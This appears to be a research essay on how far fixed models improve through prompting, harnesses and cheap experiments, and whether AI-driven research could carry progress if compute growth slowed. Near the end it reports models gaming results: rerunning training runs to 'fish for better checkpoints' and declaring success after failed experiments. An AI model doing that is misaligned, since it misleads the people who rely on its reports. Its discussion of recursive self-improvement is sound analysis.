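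A later test was less successful. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. On 30 AIME problems from 2025, the score rose from 9.6% with ordinary sampling to 13.8%, but always taking the most probable token gave 13.3%. On 90 older problems, the score did not improve. The share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, partly because more of them got stuck in repetition. The method relies on the model assigning higher probability to right answers than to wrong ones, which was barely true of PaLM in the voting experiments and may often be false on hard problems.

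The rewriting also takes a lot of computation. With the settings in that test, 16 blocks and 10 rewrites per block, the model writes about 43 times as many tokens as in one ordinary answer. A user could instead spend those tokens on about 43 ordinary answers and take a vote among them. A newer version, *Power-SMC* (2026), develops many answers in parallel and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. Another, *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), concentrates the rewriting on the few places where the model is uncertain what to write next.

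### Dividing the credit

The STaR experiments show why it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from a prompting method and how much from training. Zelikman and colleagues tested GPT-J with and without written reasoning, and with and without fine-tuning.

| GPT-J's method | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, answer only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 36.6 | 3.1 |
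| Fine-tuned, answer only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| Fine-tuned, with reasoning (STaR) | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, reasoning added 15.7 points without fine-tuning and 12.5 with it, or 24% to 30% of the total gain of 51.6. On GSM8K, it added 0.1 points without fine-tuning and 4.9 with it, or 1% to 64% of the total gain. GPT-J was too weak for the prompt to help with mathematics until training had improved its reasoning. In such cases, most of the gain requires both reasoning and training, so any division of it between the two is arbitrary.

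R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million attempts during training. If they averaged 10,000 tokens each, generating them and training on them took about 1.6 × 10²² operations. That is roughly 11,000 times the compute of the GSM8K run that showed how much reasoning could help PaLM, but about 0.5% of the compute DeepSeek had used to pre-train the base model.

Further gains from reinforcement learning take much more compute. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's charts that raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning or 100 times as much inference compute. The first large increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because they started from almost nothing. A tenfold increase from 1% to 10% of the pre-training compute raises the total by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much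 compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord judged from an xAI chart that Grok 4's reinforcement learning compute had matched its pre-training compute by July 2025.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that training adds no new abilities, it makes a model more likely to succeed on the first attempt, which a prompt alone often does not. Their base model solved 69.1% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, but picking out the correct solutions required an answer key. The trained model solved 28.3% on the first attempt, without an answer key. Where a reliable check exists, as with formal proofs, a developer can either train the model once or run many attempts at every problem. For most other work, users need a model that is usually right the first time, and so far training has been the main way to get one.

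## Whether the gains from a fixed model run out

Two limits could end the gains from a fixed model. A model reaches the elicitation limit when it reliably solves every task it can sometimes solve, because better prompts and harnesses then have no unused ability to bring out. The expansion limit is that some tasks stay out of the model's reach in any reasonable number of attempts, whatever harness it runs in. A model could reach the first limit while a new tool or a better way of dividing the work still let it solve new tasks.

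### A fixed model can run any program

Theory puts almost no limit on expansion. A model that reads a limited amount of text, and always gives the same reply to the same text, is equivalent to a finite-state machine. It therefore can't carry out computations that need unlimited memory. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an external memory removes this restriction. He used Flan-U-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and left its weights alone. Together with a simple harness, it simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program that a computer can. This machine reads and writes symbols on a tape and is always in one of 15 states. Each step works like this:

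1. The harness fetches the stored prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape, which is 0 or 1.
2. The model completes the prompt. In state A with the symbol 0, for example, its reply means "write 0, move right and go to state B".
3. The harness finds these instructions by simple pattern matching, updates the memory and returns to the first step.

Fifteen states and two symbols would give 30 possible prompts, but one state behaves the same way for both symbols, so there are 29. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model completed every one correctly. At a temperature of 0, the same prompt always gets the same reply, so those 29 checks cover a computation of any length.

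The system was hard to build and is inefficient. Some other models failed the test, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow rules of the form "if, then, else", so Schuurmans rewrote them all as "if, then". If a prompt takes 1,000 tokens, one step of the machine needs about 10¹⁵ operations, while an ordinary chip needs only a handful. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that the pattern matching does part of the computing, and proves that a language model can simulate a universal machine without it if allowed to write indefinitely.

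A model that can run any program still needs the right one for a given problem. Someone has to write that program, and a good enough one can make the model unnecessary, as the 503-line harness did when it completed household tasks in ALFWorld without calling its model. So a better harness could in principle still take a model further, but this is of little practical use. The practical questions are who can design the harness, how reliable each step is and how much it costs.

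### Buying reliability with more calls

A model can fail at a long task even if every step is easy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* is about a puzzle in which the player moves 20 disks from one peg to another, one at a time. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. If a model got each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake would be practically zero.

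Voting on every move changes this. Suppose the first answer to receive three votes wins. A wrong move then needs at least three wrong votes out of at most five, which has a probability of about

10 × 0.001³ = 10⁻⁸.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system named MAKER completed every move of a puzzle without an error. Three votes settled most moves, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that, though a few took many more rounds. The chance of any mistake over the whole puzzle is about 1%, with roughly three times as many calls.

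This puzzle suits the method unusually well because a simple rule gives the right move at every step. Few people could divide a research project or a large program into a million steps that a model almost always gets right. If a model usually gets a step wrong, voting makes an error on that step more likely.

A harness can also combine steps into a computation that the model could not do in one go. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) proved this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* for the task of finding whether a path links two points in a directed network. If standard conjectures hold, transformers can't do this task with few or no intermediate tokens. With the harness, the model only has to determine whether one point connects directly to another. The harness keeps track of the points it has visited and those it still has to explore, and it needs at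 most N² such answers for a network of N points.

Experiments by Gai and colleagues suggest that a larger model or longer reasoning can replace this kind of harness. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, solved about 31% of competition mathematics problems in one set by itself. A harness that had it write many solutions and repeatedly merge them into new ones reached 43.6%, using 85 calls per problem. When the researchers trained the model to reproduce these sessions in a single pass, it levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained in the same way closed the gap. In a separate test on 20-step arithmetic problems, a tiny model matched its own harness once its training covered 19 or 20 of the steps.

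### Optimised harnesses over many attempts

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested whether harness optimisation achieves in practice the expansion that theory allows. They used the test that Yue and colleagues had applied to reinforcement learning. They gave a fixed model up to 128 attempts at every task, with its original harness and with an optimised one, to see whether the original harness would catch up in coverage. For comparison, they also ran a stronger system in the original harness, either a larger model from the same family or the same model with higher reasoning effort.

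Meta-Harness produced the optimised harnesses, with Claude Opus 5 writing up to two new versions in each of 20 rounds. The first experiment compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with GPT-OSS-120B on three classification tasks. The models had to identify the diagnosis in Symptom2Disease, the criminal charges in a case in LawBench, and the starting chemicals of a reaction in USPTO. Each cell of the table gives the score after one attempt and the coverage after 64.

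| Task | 20B, original harness (%) | 20B, optimised harness (%) | 120B, original harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 82.1 → 95.8 | 84.7 → 94.8 | 85.1 → 95.8 |
| LawBench | 18.9 → 53.0 | 44.0 → 56.0 | 28.0 → 60.0 |
| USPTO | 6.3 → 28.0 | 9.6 → 32.0 | 16.9 → 35.0 |

On LawBench, the small model with the optimised harness led the large one by 16.05 points after one attempt. The lead disappeared at 11 attempts, and after 64 the small model trailed by 4 points. Most of the small model's gain from the optimised harness was elicitation. With the original harness, it had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. With the optimised one, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. Those 49 cases accounted for 21 of the 25 points it gained on a single attempt.

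The larger model showed the same pattern. With a harness optimised for it, its single-attempt LawBench score rose from 28.0% to 38.7%, but its coverage after 64 attempts went from 60% to 59%.

Coverage may understate what the optimised harness did for these tasks. The temperature was 0, and the original harness varied the prompts by drawing new examples for every attempt. A harness that selects the most relevant examples probably produces more similar prompts across attempts, so it may lose some lucky successes without making the model less capable. For a user who gets one answer and can't check it, 44% is also better than 28%. Coverage matters more to someone who can check the answers or wants to collect rare successes as training data.

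### Hard tasks

Kim and colleagues also tested two tasks in which the model's actions affect what it sees next. On HotpotQA, they compared Qwen3-8B, which could search Wikipedia twice for each question, with the stronger Qwen3-32B. On AppWorld, a set of everyday jobs in simulated phone apps, they compared GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort with the same model at high effort.

Across all tasks, the optimised harnesses came close to or beat the stronger systems. The table shows coverage after 128 attempts only for tasks the benchmarks label as hard, with a range where two optimised harnesses differed.

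| Hard tasks | Original harness (%) | Optimised harnesses (%) | Stronger system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7 | 70.7 to 73.2 | 78.1 |
| AppWorld | 82.5 | 88.9 to 92.1 | 92.1 |

On the hard HotpotQA questions, optimisation raised the single-attempt score but added little or no coverage. None of the 40 harnesses from one search beat the larger model on these questions at any number of attempts. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions. The single-attempt score rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, while coverage stayed at 73.2%.

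The differences in coverage amount to only a few questions. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, of which the original harness solved 29, the optimised ones 29 or 30, and the larger model 32. The repeated searches used the same test questions, so they don't make the larger model's lead of two or three questions much more certain. The evidence that harness optimisation had little effect on coverage is stronger than the evidence that the larger model had a real advantage.

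The AppWorld results point the other way. The percentages are consistent with a set of 63 hard jobs, of which the optimised harnesses solved 4 to 6 that the original harness had not solved in 128 attempts. This is a modest expansion, and the original harness might still have solved those jobs with more attempts. The stronger system, which scored 92.1%, was the same fixed model at a higher effort setting, so its score is also a gain without training and shows that the original medium-effort harness had not reached the model's limit.

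A small model with an optimised harness sometimes outperformed a much larger one. Over all HotpotQA questions, GPT-OSS-20B reached 89.0% coverage with an optimised harness, while GPT-OSS-120B reached 85.3% with the original harness. But raising a harness's limits did not help by itself. When Kim and colleagues let Qwen3-8B's harness make 12 model calls and 12 searches instead of 4 and 2, and read more passages per search, average coverage fell from 87.8% to 87.2%.

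### A document the old harness never found

One HotpotQA question depended on George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched once, then essentially repeated the question as its second search. It never retrieved the page about Litto in 128 attempts, and the model reported that the text didn't mention the producer. The optimised harness searched for the name found in the first search. It retrieved the page in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

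The model could evidently have used the page, but the old harness never supplied it. More attempts with that harness would probably have failed in the same way. Pass@k therefore measures what a model can solve with one harness, and a flat curve doesn't show that the same model couldn't solve more with another.

*ReCreate* (2026) tested one fixed model on software repair in five harnesses designed by people. The best harness solved 147 issues, while 184 were solved by at least one harness and only 52 by all five. *ReCreate* treats the 37 issues that the best harness missed but others solved as ones a better harness could solve. That figure is probably too high, because the five harnesses together had five attempts at each issue and the best harness had only one. Running the best harness four more times would also have solved some new issues by chance.

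A harness can also reduce the range of problems a model can solve. Kim and colleagues moved the optimised classification harness to three new datasets and gave it labelled examples from each. After 64 attempts, its coverage was 6.0, 8.0 and 11.3 points lower than the original harness's. The optimised harness's code chose a prompt based on the number and length of the labels. For a set of banking questions, it chose a prompt that allowed several labels, although each question had only one correct label. In one case, the model gave the right label but added a second, which made the answer wrong.

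### Score histories on SWE-bench Verified

Another way to look for a limit is to follow one model's best published score over time, which the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard allows for several older models. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists 107 of the leaderboard's entries with dates and scores, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* adds GPT-4o's score from the benchmark's release in August 2024. The last column shows the later harness's gain as a share of the issues initially left unsolved.

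| Model | First score in this comparison | Best later score | Time between | Share of the remainder gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.2% (August 2024) | 38.8% (October 2024) | 11 weeks | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 49.0% (October 2024) | 62.8% (February 2025) | 18 weeks | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.4% (May 2025) | 76.8% (August 2025) | 11 weeks | 16% |

GPT-4o's two scores came from successive versions of the same harness, Agentless. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) found seven entries submitted up to July 2025 that used only GPT-4o, and none scored above 38.8%. Six days before GPT-4o reached that score, Anthropic had already submitted a newer model, its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 49.0%.

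Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score rose quickly at first and then irregularly, from 49.0% to 53.0% in the first week, to 55.4% by mid-December, to 60.2% in early January and to 62.8% at the end of February. Another system reached 63.4% by using a Qwen model fine-tuned to choose among its solutions, which required a training run. By then Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose three entries up to July 2025 had a median of 63.2%. A typical result with the new model therefore matched the best result from months of work with the old one.

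A newer model did not always beat an older one's best score. The only entry named for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from November 2025, scored 74.8%, below the best score for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that best score the same month with 77.6% and reached 79.2% in December.

The software company EPAM submitted its own harness repeatedly, which gives a rough comparison of harness work with model changes.

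| Date | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 24.0 |
| 16 October 2024 | GPT-4o | 27.0 |
| 29 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.6 |
| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.4 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8 |

The score rose 12.6 points in under two weeks with the change from GPT-4o to Claude, then another 23.2 points over the next four months with a model of the same name. Some of the later rise could come from the updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the entry names don't distinguish from the original, and later harnesses may also have used more computation. Even so, the first attempt with the new model was far from the best it could do.

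Comparing models within one harness shows the effect of the model more directly. *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists Agentless scores of 38.8% with GPT-4o, 48.0% with OpenAI's o1 and 50.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacing GPT-4o with either of the other models thus added 9 to 12 points, about twice what GPT-4o had gained from a better version of Agentless.

These histories can't show that a model had reached its limit, because teams lose interest in an old model when a better one appears. The dated list has no entry named for GPT-4o alone after October 2024, so GPT-4o's record stopped rising partly because people stopped trying to beat it. On the smaller SWE-bench Lite, *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* gives a best score of 48.7% for entries labelled GPT-4, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent's first tests. The label may cover several versions of GPT-4, but the gap suggests that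 a fixed model's scores may still rise after levelling off for a short time.

### Headroom in newer models

If developers train each new model to do what the last generation's harnesses did, harnesses should have less to add. Several results fit this. Ding and colleagues ran automated searches on SWE-bench Verified. On the tasks used for the search, two older Qwen3 models gained 27 and 33 points, the more recent Qwen3.6-27B gained 8, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained none. Opus used a different search system, so the models were not the only difference. *Harness Engineering* offers the untested hypothesis that success rises quickly as a harness becomes more complex and then levels off. It notes that Mini-SWE-Agent, with a deliberately minimal harness, already solves about 74% of SWE-bench Verified issues with a leading model.

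Studies also suggest that instructions and harnesses written by a stronger model help weak models more than strong ones. Shen and colleagues' method added 25.4 points to GPT-5.4 nano's score on LiveMath but only 8.8 to that of the much stronger GPT-5.5, though the flaw in LiveMath's answer options may have inflated both gains. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 runs in which strong models built harnesses for weaker ones, on questions about what other people know and believe. The best harness raised a weak model's score from 0.489 to 0.912. Stronger models left fewer errors to correct, and their harnesses had to be more selective to avoid spoiling answers that were already right.

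A weaker model with an optimised harness can still outscore a stronger one. On a spreadsheet benchmark, GPT-5.4 nano scored 77.6% after Shen and colleagues optimised its whole harness, while GPT-5.5 scored 76.2% in a standard harness with optimised instructions. GPT-5.5 might have scored higher than nano if its whole harness had been optimised too. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also overlap between model generations. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, entries with Claude Opus 4.6 score from 60% to 83%, while one entry with the newer Opus 4.7 scores 80% and another scores 90%. As in other comparisons on this benchmark, part of the spread probably comes from time limits and tuning to the tasks.

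A smaller gain in points also doesn't always mean that a harness matters less. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o scored 23.0% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in its best harness, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 66.6% and 76.8%. The gain fell from 15.8 points to 10.2, but it rose from 21% to 31% as a share of the issues that SWE-agent had left unsolved. The best scores come from many competing teams and may include some luck, so this is weak evidence of an increase. Still, it is doubtful that the newer model had nothing more to gain from a better harness.

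A stronger model may also need a larger harness to gain anything. Gai and colleagues applied their solution-merging harness to QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to prove olympiad problems. No version with up to seven calls produced a clear gain, but one with 40 calls did.

There is new room for gains when a model starts to solve harder tasks occasionally. If it solves a task 0.1% of the time, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to only 1%. At 10% per attempt, they raise it to 65%. At 90%, they can add at most 10 percentage points. As models improve, tasks go from almost never solved to sometimes solved to usually solved. Most tasks on any one benchmark eventually reach that last stage, so a harness seems to add less and less, even if the same model would gain a great deal from it on harder work.

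The ARC-AGI-3 games show both stages. Claude Opus 4.8 improved a lot by rewriting its harness as it played. GPT-6 Astra came so close to a perfect score with a simple harness that the public games leave little room to measure what a better harness would add.

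## Whether cheap experiments could carry progress if compute growth slowed

Suppose a shortage of chips or electricity stopped developers from training each generation of models with several times the compute of the last. AI might still improve quickly if people and AI systems kept experimenting on the models that already exist. That argument needs four premises:

1. Existing models can do much more than people currently get out of them.
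2. It takes little compute to find better ways of using them.
3. AI systems can do much of the research, so there will be no shortage of researchers.
4. When one kind of improvement runs out, a new model or a new kind of method will make others possible.

Current models have unused ability, but most of the evidence comes from unfamiliar kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.8 improved its score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by about 80% when it could rewrite its harness, while strong models in mature harnesses have usually gained only a few points on established benchmarks. Experiments still cost much less than a training run, although testing long agent sessions costs far more than testing a prompt did in 2022. The other two premises are harder to judge, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on the last one.

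### A limited supply of headroom

Headroom is the improvement still available from using a fixed model better. Suppose that, for a hypothetical model, the best possible prompts, tools and harness would help as much as a 30-fold increase in training compute. Suppose also that researchers capture half of the remaining headroom each year, measured on a logarithmic scale. The first year's gain is then the square root of 30, or about 5.5-fold, because two such gains multiply to 30. The gain in year n is 30^(1/2ⁿ).

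| Year | Gain that year | Total gain so far | Headroom left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5× | 5.5× | 5.5× |
| 2 | 2.3× | 12.8× | 2.3× |
| 3 | 1.5× | 19.6× | 1.5× |
| 4 | 1.2× | 24.3× | 1.2× |

In the first year, the gains from cheap experiments are worth slightly more than a year of growth in training compute at the recent fivefold annual rate. The second year's gains are worth about six months of that growth, and the third year's about three months. The total possible gain is worth only about two years of growth.

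Faster research would deliver the gains sooner without increasing their total. If researchers captured 90% of the remaining headroom each year, the gain would be 21-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and almost nothing in the third.

Now suppose that new models or new kinds of method add headroom for a further fourfold gain every year. The yearly gain then settles at fourfold, whatever share of the available headroom researchers capture each year. If they capture only a small share, unused headroom builds up until that share amounts to a fourfold gain. The long-run pace of progress therefore depends on how quickly new headroom appears.

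Nobody has measured how much a current model could improve without further training. The estimates by Davidson and colleagues describe much older models, and the only comparable recent figure is too imprecise to help. An estimate of thirty is probably too high for a strong model on familiar tasks, but it may be too low where a new tool provides something that no amount of pre-training could.

### Harnesses that help to build better harnesses

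The gains would fade more slowly, or even grow, if each improvement made the next one easier to find. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), AI researcher Lilian Weng predicts that AI systems will start improving themselves through their harnesses, before any model directly rewrites its own weights. She expects developers to build increasingly general machinery for improving harnesses. Mature harnesses would then let AI systems do research on training, which would produce smarter models. Those models would absorb many of the earlier harness improvements, though they would still need an interface to tools and outside information. This process would depend on new training runs to continue.

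Weng describes an early experiment, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), that tried the loop with fixed models. It started with an "improver", a program that takes another program and uses a language model to produce a better version. The researchers then had the improver work on its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁; M).

Here Iₜ is the improver after round t, M is the fixed model, and û measures how well an improver does across a set of tasks. With GPT-4, performance on those tasks rose over the rounds, and the improver came to use known search strategies such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, performance fell. Weng concludes that a recursive structure is not enough unless the model can improve it.

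The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that modifies its own code, better shows how far such a loop can go. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its fixed model, it raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another coding benchmark. Weng notes that its agents matched or beat hand-designed ones. But people later reached 62.8% on SWE-bench Verified with a model also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the loop did not surpass what human designers could do.

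Whether a loop of this kind speeds up or fades depends on the return to research, r, according to Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI. Doubling all the research effort to date makes AI software 2ʳ times as efficient. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and its output rises in proportion to its efficiency. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

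Those estimates are for training methods. For a fixed model with limited headroom, r must eventually fall below 1 because the total gain cannot exceed the headroom. A better harness can speed up the search, as in the 90% example, but lasting growth requires each improvement to create new headroom.

### Whether research labour can replace compute

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes two camps. One expects a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems find algorithms that make smarter AI systems, which find still better algorithms, until several years of progress happen in one. The other agrees that progress would speed up, but expects harder problems or a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion. The UK's AI Security Institute takes neither side in its *Technical primer* on AI that builds AI (November 2026), which says that progress could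 speed up or slow down.

Much of the disagreement is about how well research labour can replace the compute used for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research models the pace of software progress as

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or artificial, and C is research compute, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. By this formula, a developer that lost 90% of its research compute could keep up its pace with 6.6 times the labour.

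The formula builds in a moderate answer to the question. Economists measure how easily one input can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, which is always 1 in a formula of this type. A more general version is

(0.55 × Lᵖ + 0.45 × Cᵖ)^(1/p),

where the elasticity is 1 / (1 − p). The table uses it to show how much faster progress would become if labour grew and compute stayed the same.

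| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (labour replaces compute easily) | 4.8× | 35× | no limit |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5× | 12.6× | no limit |
| 0.5 (labour replaces compute poorly) | 2.0× | 2.2× | 2.2× |

In the last row, even unlimited researchers could little more than double the pace, because they would be waiting for experiments to finish.

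Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 review of gains without retraining and now works at Forethought, thinks an explosion is plausible. Ho credits Davidson and Daniel Eth with pointing out that estimates of r assumed software progress of only threefold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, which would raise r several-fold and make an explosion much more likely.

Ho also gives a reason to think the estimates of r are too high. Some efficiency gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger training runs, and those gains would stop if training compute stopped growing. Small experiments can also mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

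Ho leans towards the view that compute is a strong bottleneck and now thinks an explosion is less likely, but still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in a year. Improvements in data could be one way around the bottleneck, if they depend less on scale than improvements in model design have.

Research on prompts and harnesses avoids some of these problems. Researchers can test a harness on the finished model, so they don't have to guess how it will work at a larger scale. Each experiment also takes little compute, so labour can probably replace compute more easily here than in research on pre-training. But there is less to find, because a fixed model can improve only so much without further training. AI systems doing the research would also need chips, so in a shortage they would compete with experiments and paying customers for the same hardware.

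### Faster research at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

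Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

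Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be to double the rate of progress. She treats capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If each used to contribute one unit a year, progress was two units. To double that to four while compute still contributes one, efficiency has to contribute three, so it must grow three times as fast. If efficiency already contributed two-thirds of the total, it would have to grow 2.5 times as fast.

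Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3. If labour and research compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Since ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, Cotra puts the present labour figure at around 10, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before METR's assessment, Redwood Research considered even a fourfold effect of this kind very unlikely.

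On Cotra's figures, progress could also be faster than its old pace even if training compute stopped growing. In the first example, efficiency would still contribute three units a year, 1.5 times the old total. In the second, the pace would be about 1.7 times the old one. This is the most encouraging calculation for those who expect continued gains, but it assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate without larger training runs, which the other camp doubts.

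It also assumes that researchers would still have enough compute for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that research compute probably grew too, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. If labour and research compute rose by the same factor, Greenblatt's formula attributes 55% of the combined effect to labour. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. If extra chips were expensive or hard to get, research compute would have grown less and AI's share would be larger.

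*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding concerns a company that can still add compute. Outsiders also cannot check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

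The index compares different models, each produced by training, so none of this measures how far a fixed model can improve. Better harnesses may have contributed indirectly by making Claude a more useful research assistant, but better models did too. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours. This 1.8-fold speed-up in their work came from changing the model, and it applies to one task with an easily measured goal.

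### Models asked to invent a training method

A test by Epoch AI gave less favourable results for AI models doing research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to develop a new post-training technique. They compared the results with a recent method developed by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method or had internet access.

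On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and after correcting for that, the gain that counted was 15% of the human method's. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Both wrote in their records that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

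A lack of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised the human method, scored highest by partly rebuilding it but still did not match its performance. Fable 5 also failed to match it when given the original paper.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave models the related task of training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. None of the models found a fundamentally new method, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the rest by choosing experiments well, carrying them out carefully and interpreting noisy results sensibly.

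Both tests involve changing weights, so they provide little direct evidence of how well AI can design prompts and harnesses. That work may suit current models better, since a new combination of familiar parts is often enough. In HarnessOpt-Bench, successive GPT models achieved a rapidly growing share of the possible improvement over a basic harness. But the habit of searching for lucky results would do more harm in harness research, because chance can easily produce a difference as large as the real gain.

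Weng expects this problem to persist wherever nobody can check results quickly and precisely. Automated searches work best on goals such as faster code, and much worse when success depends on judging which question is worth asking. Weng cites an experiment in which models with only basic tools tried to turn four research ideas, selected by experts, into papers and completed just one. The models tended to drift from the proposed method to a simpler one and to declare success after failed experiments. A better harness might have prevented some of these failures, for example by keeping records for the models to consult later.

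### New headroom without more compute

Training would continue if compute growth slowed. Even with a constant supply of chips, a developer could train a new model each year on better data, and that model might have new room for improvement without further training. Harness research could supply some of the data. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes improving a harness for both its immediate performance and the quality of the training data it produces.

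Some early evidence suggests that improving the harness and training the model can work well together. *A primer on self-improving agent harnesses* describes a system that gained an average of 14.5% on three benchmarks by improving its harness, and another 4.7% when it also updated the model. The 14.5% gain may partly reflect shortcuts, because one of the benchmarks was ALFWorld, where a different search had relied on them. Weng considers the evidence for a similar system, SIA, provisional, because its baselines were weak and the model doing the tasks was much weaker than the models improving it.

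Without new models, new room for improvement would have to come from new kinds of method. Written reasoning, code interpreters and agent loops all provided some, and people who expect continued gains can reasonably say that few would have predicted them. AI systems doing research could also try far more ideas than people can. Those who expect a stall can answer that long reasoning, the most important recent method, needed reinforcement learning to work well. Weng adds that automated searches tend to settle on variants of one successful solution, which makes them less likely to find something really new.

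A chip shortage would also limit how widely people could use new methods that need a lot of inference compute. It would therefore favour improvements that save compute, such as an interface that helps an agent finish in fewer steps.
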